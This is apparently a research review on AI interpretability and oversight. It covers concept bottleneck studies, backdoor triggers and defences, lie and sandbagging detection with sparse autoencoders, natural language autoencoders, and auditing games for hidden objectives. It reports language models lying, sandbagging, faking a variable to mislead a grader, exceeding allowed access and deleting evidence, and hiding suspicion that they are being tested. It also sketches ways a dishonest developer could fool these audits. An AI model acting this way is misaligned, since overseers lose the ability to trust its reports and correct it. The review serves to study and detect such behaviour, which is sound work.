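Many features didn't respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of these. For each feature, Gemini wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated it, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stopped responding. It judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature, though the standard was strict because a feature had to ignore wording entirely. No human readers checked the labels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some features may mix verbal cues with real reasoning, or that a model's reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single label could identify it.

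## Do people notice when a concept label is wrong?

People notice some wrong labels when they can check them against a picture, but they miss most. The main evidence comes from experiments with concept bottleneck models, which let people see the model's concepts and sometimes correct them. In most of these experiments, the model itself made the errors. When three experts looked for deliberately altered concepts, they did no better than guessing.

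### How a reader corrects a concept

Bogani and colleagues built a bottleneck model that distinguishes between two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The model scores each photograph on six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It classifies the bird as a Savannah sparrow if the total is zero or more, and as a Le Conte's sparrow otherwise.

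Suppose only three concepts mattered, with weights of 1.0 for a striped chest, 0.5 for a white throat and −0.8 for a warm-coloured chest. If the model scores a bird −0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 on these, the total is −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.52, and the answer is "Le Conte's sparrow". A reader who can see stripes on the chest clicks on that concept, which sets its score to 1. The total becomes 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.32 = 0.98, and the answer changes to "Savannah sparrow".

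The reader sees each concept as a blue box if the model detected it and a grey box if it didn't, but doesn't see the scores. Two birds with the same blue boxes can therefore get different answers, and the researchers told participants this.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of the two sparrows. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts as well. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Everyone who saw the model's answers knew it could make mistakes.

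People who could change the concepts changed wrong ones much more often than right ones.

| | Birds | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detected concepts that people changed | 33% | 22% |
| Correctly detected concepts that people changed | 5% | 9% |
| People who never changed a concept | 30 of 86 | 31 of 87 |

The first two rows are close to a hit rate and a false alarm rate, but a click is an imperfect sign of what someone noticed. The instructions encouraged people to explore, so some may have clicked on a correct concept to see what would happen. Others may have noticed an error and left it alone. About a third of the people never changed anything, so the rest must have changed about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

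The bird concepts were probably easier to check than the email concepts. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present, they agreed 90% of the time for birds but only 74% for emails. A reader can hardly be sure that a model has misjudged an email's "operational tone" if the researchers can't agree on it themselves. The researchers had also picked photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. But people were also more confident with emails, choosing the highest confidence rating 25% of the time, compared with 12% for birds, so they may have felt less need to look at the concepts. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

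Some of the bird names were also imprecise because the researchers had changed them to make them easier to understand. The model had learned "brown crown" from its training data, but participants saw this concept labelled "crested head". A concept for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, became "warm-coloured eyebrow". When a participant disagreed with the model about a crest, the problem may have been the name rather than what the model detected.

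The most important cases for an overseer are those where the model's answer is wrong. The table shows how often people still gave the right answer.

| What people saw | Birds | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | about 69% | between 55% and 68% |
| The model's answer | about 55% | 55% |
| The answer and the concepts | about 50% | 68% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 60% | between 55% and 68% |
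| The same, counting only people who changed a concept | 65% | not reported |

Bogani and colleagues give percentages for only some of these groups. The figures marked "about" are calculated from their averages and could be off by four or five points. The ranges for emails come from the order of the groups in their statistical analysis.

When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts resisted the mistake better than people who saw only its answer. But they did little or no better than people without help, so the concepts seem mainly to have undone the harm of seeing a wrong answer. When the model was wrong about a bird, there were no significant differences between the four groups, although people without help scored highest. The concepts were more useful when the model was right. In those cases, people who saw the concepts identified 90% of the birds correctly, compared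 with 74% for people without help.

Bogani and colleagues are more positive about letting people change concepts. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others, but there was no such benefit for emails (82% and 83%). Overall accuracy for birds was 83% among people who could change concepts. It rose to 86% when the researchers left out those who never changed one, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer.

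The researchers attribute this rise mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, but their figures don't support that. Accuracy rose by five percentage points on the two birds in ten that the model got wrong, which adds 1 point to the overall figure, and by two points on the eight it got right, which adds 1.6. People who used the concepts may also have been more careful to begin with. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference for emails.

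Noticing a wrong concept can also mislead people. In a further analysis of birds that the model had identified correctly, wrong concepts seemed to make people more likely to reject the model's answer if they could see the concepts but not change them. People who could change the concepts did not show this pattern. The evidence is weak, because no photograph had more than two wrong concepts and the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042). But the problem is plausible, because someone who notices a wrong label may mistakenly conclude that the answer is wrong too.

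All of these errors were natural, and the photograph or email was always on the screen, so anyone who doubted the label "striped chest" could look at the bird. An overseer can't check most labels inside a language model this directly. If a feature is labeled "deception", she can read texts that activate it, but she can't look at the activation and see whether it represents deception. It would be surprising if she caught a larger share of wrong labels than people did with the sparrows.

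### Skin specialists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs of skin. Each showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The participants saw the diagnoses of a bottleneck model, which diagnosed seven of the ten correctly, along with concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The participants could change each concept with a slider.

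Seven of the 12 doctors changed a concept at least once, and together they did so in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. In those cases they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they changed nothing. Since the model was right only 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who left the concepts alone trusted it too much. But the doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model. The model may also have been right more often about the photographs for which they saw nothing to correct.

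Changing concepts made almost no difference to the diagnoses: doctors who did so were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answers, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently than a doctor would. So a label may have been wrong even if correcting it doesn't change the answer.

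Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game, so it made more mistakes reading the cards. Its recommended move was right 81% of the time in tests, compared with 99% for the other model. The researchers had in a sense planted these concept errors, but they had not designed them to look plausible.

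Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 29 never did, even though checking was unusually easy because players could read the cards themselves. The other 23 made about two thirds of their changes to the weaker model. As the games went on, they made fewer changes to correct concepts but kept changing wrong ones at a steady rate, which suggests that they learned which concepts needed correcting. Players made better moves if they saw the concepts than if they saw only the model's advice (p = 0.042), but also changing the concepts brought no significant further improvement.

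### How many labels a person can check

Bogani and colleagues kept their list to only six concepts because *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that people get worse at recognising concepts as the list grows. That study recruited 125 participants online. Most of them looked at photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present.

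| Concepts on the list | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

When the list was longer, people spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 to 29 percentage points in each group.

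People need to recognise a concept to check a model's label for it, although these participants weren't checking labels. Someone who overlooks a lamp in a bedroom won't notice that it's missing from the model's labels. The percentages cover only concepts that were present, so they don't show how often people marked concepts that were absent.

When people chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. That limit is high for an overseer who has to catch errors, because recognition had already fallen by more than ten points at 16 concepts. Even 32 is far fewer than the 112 concepts in an earlier bottleneck model for birds, or the millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder. An overseer could look at a short selection, but a dishonest developer would want to choose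 what it leaves out.

### Looking for concepts that someone has altered

A long list of concepts also gives a deceiver more places to hide something. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, planted hidden triggers in bottleneck models. Each trigger was a combination of concept values that made the model give an answer the attacker had chosen. In the main bird experiments, a trigger used 20 of the 116 concepts.

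They then tested whether people could recognise the altered concepts. Three computer vision experts inspected 60 lists of concepts for bird photographs. The researchers told the experts that they had put a trigger in 30 of the lists, and asked them to identify those 30 and to avoid relying on the photographs or species names. The counts below were calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Inspector | Altered lists flagged | Clean lists flagged | Accuracy |
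|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 52% |
| Expert 2 | 8 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 48% |
| Expert 3 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 48% |

Together, the three experts flagged 39 of 90 altered lists and 40 of 90 clean ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. The paper emphasises a measure called the F1 score, which gives no credit for leaving clean lists unflagged. The first expert scored far higher on it than the other two (0.67, against 0.34 and 0.06), but only because that expert flagged almost everything. GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model now long out of date, also flagged almost everything. In each of three attempts, it flagged 26 to 29 of the altered lists and every clean one.

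The first expert complained that there were too many concepts and that much of the data was mislabelled. Bogani and colleagues explain that this collection of bird photographs assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird seen from behind may still have the label "striped breast". A few deliberate errors are much harder to spot when the honest labels already contain many.

Unlike most participants in studies of misleading explanations, who had no warning, these experts knew exactly what kind of tampering to look for. But they were not supposed to compare the concepts with the photograph, which would have been the most obvious check. They also judged altered lists rather than a working model's output. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a user gives the finished model a photograph, not a list, so an attacker would need a photograph that produced the right combination of concepts. The test therefore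 shows that three experts couldn't find an unfamiliar pattern in long lists. They might still have noticed a concept that contradicted the photograph, such as "striped" for a plain chest.

This is the closest these studies come to measuring whether people detect deliberately falsified concept labels. A better test would falsify a few concepts, let people compare them with the picture, and count hits and false alarms. Lai and colleagues falsified the concepts but discouraged people from making that comparison. Bogani and colleagues allowed it, but the errors in their study were natural rather than deliberate. The studies that falsified concept activation vectors and neuron names didn't test readers.

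### Outvoting a hidden trigger

Lai and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, an existing program that looks for signs of hidden triggers, but it didn't find the trigger either. It flagged two bird species as the attacker's likely targets, but the real target was a different species.

Another approach is to weaken a trigger without finding it. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes ConceptGuard, a defence that sorts the concepts into groups with similar meanings and trains a separate classifier on each group. The classifiers vote on the answer. If all the altered concepts are in one group, they can mislead only one classifier, and the others can outvote it.

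The researchers tested this on birds with four groups and on other animals with six, using a basic attack and a stronger one with more carefully chosen concepts.

| Data and attack | How often the trigger worked without ConceptGuard | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, basic | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, stronger | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, basic | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, stronger | 63.8% | 9.2% |

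The models were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as before, or slightly more accurate. But the protection depended on the number of groups. With four groups, the basic attack on the animal data worked 48.8% of the time, so the defence didn't help. With five, the stronger attack worked 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than without the defence. With ten, the defence worked well in every test, and the attacks succeeded between 4% and 19% of the time.

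The paper also proves that a trigger can't change the answer if the number of concepts it alters is at most half the winning answer's lead in the vote. With four classifiers, the largest possible lead is four votes, so the proof covers triggers of at most two concepts. The triggers in the experiments had 20 concepts for birds and 17 for animals. The defence reduced their success, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would do so against another trigger of that size.

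ConceptGuard doesn't show an overseer that a trigger exists, and the researchers didn't test whether it helps people find one. It has to be part of the model's training, so it could protect an honest developer whose training data someone else has tampered with, but a developer who planted the trigger could leave it out.

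## Do the labels inside a language model show when it deceives?

The labels don't reliably show when a language model deceives. When language models lied to win a game, most features labeled as related to deception stayed inactive, and turning such features down didn't stop the lies. Natural language autoencoders have done better, producing descriptions of suspicions and apparent tricks that a model left out of its output. But these descriptions also contain made-up details, and nobody can check them against what the model actually believed.

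### Lying to win a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted a party game in which players on two rival teams, the Liberals and the Fascists, hide their loyalties. They gave each language model a made-up record of the game so far, in which it secretly led the Fascists. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The game had a law against lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, but might win if it claimed to be a Liberal.

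All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show how often they lie, since the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30 and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The models were also prompted to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so a model that bluffed was arguably following instructions. Still, the game produced statements that were certainly false, which are needed to test the labels.

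DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at automatically labelled features in Gemma 2 while it lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. That feature would be a useful lie detector only if it stayed inactive when players told the truth, but a game about hidden loyalties might activate it even then.

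The researchers also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, from lying by adjusting more than 100 features related to deception. In this version of the game, the teams were Snails and Slugs, and the model was secretly the "Slugmaster". It kept claiming to be a Snail whether the researchers turned the features up or turned them down as far as they would go. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they turned down a feature about bananas.

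A likely explanation is that these labels describe what a text is about rather than whether the model is lying. A "deception" feature, for example, can respond to a spy novel. The sentence "I am a Liberal" is not about deception, even when it is a lie. Turning down a topic feature can stop a model from writing about that topic, as it did with bananas, but a model can lie without mentioning deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that lying may depend on calculations spread over many features, so no single label would capture it. Their experiments were too small to decide between these explanations, and they call the findings preliminary.

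### Separating insider trades from refusals

The same researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade shares on inside information and sorted its answers by whether it made the trade, found the trade but did not make it, or did neither. They plotted the feature activations on a map that puts similar patterns close together. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both with labelled features from a small Llama model and with unlabelled features from a large one.

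The clusters may only reflect what each kind of answer is about, though DeLeeuw and colleagues see them as a sign of how models represent ethical decisions. The features that best separated the two groups were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares contains quantities and code, and a refusal usually doesn't. An overseer could also see from the answer itself whether the model had made the trade. The experiment compared breaking a rule with obeying it, so it doesn't show that unlabelled features can reveal a lie.

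### Using every feature to detect lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features help to detect lies. They trained simple classifiers on 1,000 examples that included invented facts, omissions and exaggerations. One classifier used the full activations at a layer of Gemma 2 27B, and another used the 131,072 autoencoder features for the same layer. Neither used the features' labels. They then tested the classifiers on four other kinds of lie.

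Each score below is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, the researchers trained a new classifier on half of the lies of each kind and tested it on the other half. This classifier used the model's features after the researchers had asked it, in a follow-up question, whether its last answer was deceptive.

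| Kind of lie | Full activations | Autoencoder features | Features, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

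The features did about as well as the full activations, so the autoencoder seems to have kept most of the information about lying that these classifiers could use. But the classifiers had trouble using it without examples of the right kind of lie. In the last row, they did worse than chance, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. An overseer could reverse the scores, but only if she knew in advance what kind of lie to expect.

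Even the best ordinary result would be hard to use. At its default setting, the classifier that used the features caught 86% of the model's lies about itself, but given its score of 0.67, it must also have flagged at least a fifth of the honest answers. It caught 11% to 29% of the other kinds of lie.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also deceive by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders, but the researchers later looked at the most active features in two of the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. They already knew that both were sandbagging, which makes suspicious features easier to notice.

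Some labels did look suspicious. Features about programming errors, hedging and refusal appeared more often among the top features of Cedar and Oak than among those of the ordinary Llama model they were built from. But the ordinary model's most active feature during the tests was labeled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model wasn't explicitly refusing anything. That feature was not among its top 20 in ordinary chat. An auditor could easily have concluded that an honest model was withholding information.

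Another feature, about the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat. But it was not among Cedar's top features, and it only weakly tracked how much the model was sandbagging. It stood out most when Cedar was compared with the original Llama model and with Cedar after the researchers had supplied the password, but the auditors could make neither comparison. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

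Accurate labels might not be enough to reveal deception in a case like this. The researchers had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, and they acknowledge that their models may not represent themselves as underperforming. Classifiers trained to detect deception did respond to Cedar on many tests, so it probably had some such representation. But if a model can deceive without representing that it is doing so, even perfectly accurate labels would not show the deception.

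### How a natural language autoencoder works

A feature's label stays the same each time the feature is active, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. They run a text through the original model and record its activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
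2. One copy, the "verbalizer", receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The other copy, the "reconstructor", reads only those passages and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The error is called the reconstruction loss:

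loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over many activations. Researchers usually convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing h̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

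At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each, then train both copies on these guesses. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

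The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a model's written reasoning, which may also read like a report of how the model reached its answer without being one.

### Suspicions that a model did not voice

Even so, NLAs have produced descriptions that researchers could partly confirm. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

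Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for a popular coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations with users.

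The researchers couldn't check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its beliefs. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the number of suspicious descriptions rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the number fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

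These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something about being tested, but the percentages mean little. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the any-of-50 rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the relevant part of a long answer.

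A model that suspects it is being tested may not say so simply because nobody asked, and keeping quiet isn't lying. An overseer still needs to know about the suspicion, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

### Descriptions that mention deception

Claude Mythos Preview's false "No_macro_used=True" variable, which the NLA described as a trick to mislead a grader, is closer to real deception. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself more access than it was allowed and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

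An overseer might have suspected both from the model's actions alone, since the script contained the forbidden macro and the model had visibly deleted evidence. The NLA's output also described a motive, which is harder to confirm.

A description that mentions deception can also be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces the model's calculations, supported this by showing that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Someone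 who read only the description of that token might have concluded that the model planned to lie.

Researchers can sometimes test a description by editing it. In a simpler experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This suggests that the description reflected something that affected the answer, but the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

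Bazzani and Mossing ran a test in which they knew the model's statements were false. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, clerical tasks it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it reliably made up a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model represented the result as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions suggested this when the model had not made anything up. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers decided not to use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

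### What the descriptions invent

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those that gave a specific detail. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims when they read NLA descriptions, and use other methods to check what they find.

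Deleting a single true claim from a description generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use the reconstructor to reliably check any individual claim.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar weakness in an NLA for another small Qwen model. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader and measured how close each description came to the real activation. In all 320 comparisons, the NLA's own description came closer than a description of an activation from another conversation. But when he compared the NLA's description with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, that is not clearly different from chance.

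Denamganaï treated the NLA's original descriptions as true, which may make the NLA look slightly worse than it is. Many of their claims were probably false already, and replacing one false claim with another shouldn't affect the reconstruction consistently. On the other hand, the reconstructor had been trained with the verbalizer and could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

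A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that a given sentence is right, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges the faithfulness of each claim instead of scoring the whole description.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by using a language model as a judge, which rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged instead. But the judge could assess only claims about the text and what might come next. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's "inner state" because it had no way to check them. The training therefore gave no direct feedback on the claims that matter most for detecting deception.

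### Whether a description reveals more than the input

An overseer might learn nothing from an accurate description that she couldn't learn from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two other methods that turn activations into text, Patchscopes and LIT. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama model, LIT got 64% right on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model, given only the original text, also got 64%.

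The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. When the describing model had not learned these facts, neither method recovered any of them from the first model's activations. When only the describing model had been taught the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But a describing model that has learned more than the model it describes may answer from its own training instead of from the other model's activations.

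Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, whose verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, with the same knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing tested them by asking Qwen3-8B to work out an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not have needed the NLA for these questions.

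NLAs may be less useful for explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether NLA descriptions could show which of its wrong answers the hint had caused. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA made it better at this. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

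### Whether the descriptions echo their starting text

Because the verbalizer first learns from another model's guesses, its descriptions might just repeat the kind of content in those guesses. Researchers tested this by altering the guesses for a small Qwen model. They first gave every guess an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes doesn't help rebuild any particular activation. When they instead worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, mentions of it fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps.

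False guesses about the text had a much more lasting effect. The researchers had Claude write related but untrue guesses about each text and trained an NLA on them. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA trained on ordinary guesses, but only 0.7% of its claims were accurate, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA was itself far less accurate than Anthropic's, and its accuracy had fallen during training, from 21% after the warm start.

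The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. A dishonest developer might be able to exploit this. A stock phrase saying the model is honest would probably disappear during training, as the sentence about Carthage did, but falsehoods tailored to each text might survive. An auditor who checked only the FVE would then see almost no difference.

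## Do auditors who can read internal labels find hidden objectives?

Auditors who can read internal labels sometimes find hidden objectives, but seldom because of the labels. AI agents investigating models with planted objectives rarely learned much from lists of labelled sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that they couldn't learn by talking to the models. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped more in one test, although the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Human auditors have taken part in only a few tests of this kind, and their results range from perfect to worse than guessing.

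### A model with a secret motive

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and a second team tries to find out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe is a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it believes a reward model would score highly. A reward model grades a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. Claude learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could do harm, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of the 52. An auditor who notices the preference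 for chocolate has found only one of these habits, and to win she has to find the single motive behind all of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. With only four teams, though, the true success rate of such teams could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes in this kind of exercise also depended crucially on access to the model's training data. An auditor who can search that data for "reward model" may simply come across the invented study.

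People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they would already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that Anthropic researchers built to play it many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. On its own, it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers also used this game to develop it.

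They found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. But the two may have helped in the same way. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same documents as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents. If so, its labels helped the agents find what was in the training data, which an auditor with access to the data could have searched directly.

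### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested whether the agent could find the model's motive without seeing any training data. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. With the NLA, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts, according to Anthropic. Without it, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

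When the agent succeeded, it typically asked for something like a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some of these described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The NLA helped the agent see what the odd habits had in common, but didn't significantly increase the number it found. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

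A 13% success rate is still useful if an overseer can repeat the audit. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one found the motive would be 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰). She would then have to test the ten reports to learn which, if any, was right.

The result depended on which layer the researchers used. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. They also trained one two thirds of the way through the model, and found frequent mentions of specific habits in its output but none of reward models. They had used that same depth in their general tests of NLAs, so an auditor who copied it for an unfamiliar model would have missed the motive.

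Like other NLAs, this one started as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned about the Oxford study and may have drawn partly on that knowledge. It sometimes named the study even in response to general questions. This might not matter to an overseer who only wants to learn the secret, but it makes the test weaker evidence that the descriptions show what the model is computing.

The grading may also have slightly favoured the NLA. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew its habits were documented reward-model biases, and the researchers had changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a good reason, since the old rules undervalued reports with that kind of evidence, and they adjusted the new rules to match their own judgments of 22 reports.

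With access to all the training data, the agent again did better with the NLA than without it. But it did better still when the researchers gave it only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. It then searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. With all the data, the agent assumed that the problem came from a later stage and mostly searched there.

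### One investigator and 56 models

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that describe it and through conversations that show it. They then made two versions of each resulting model, one more resistant to questioning, for a total of 56 models.

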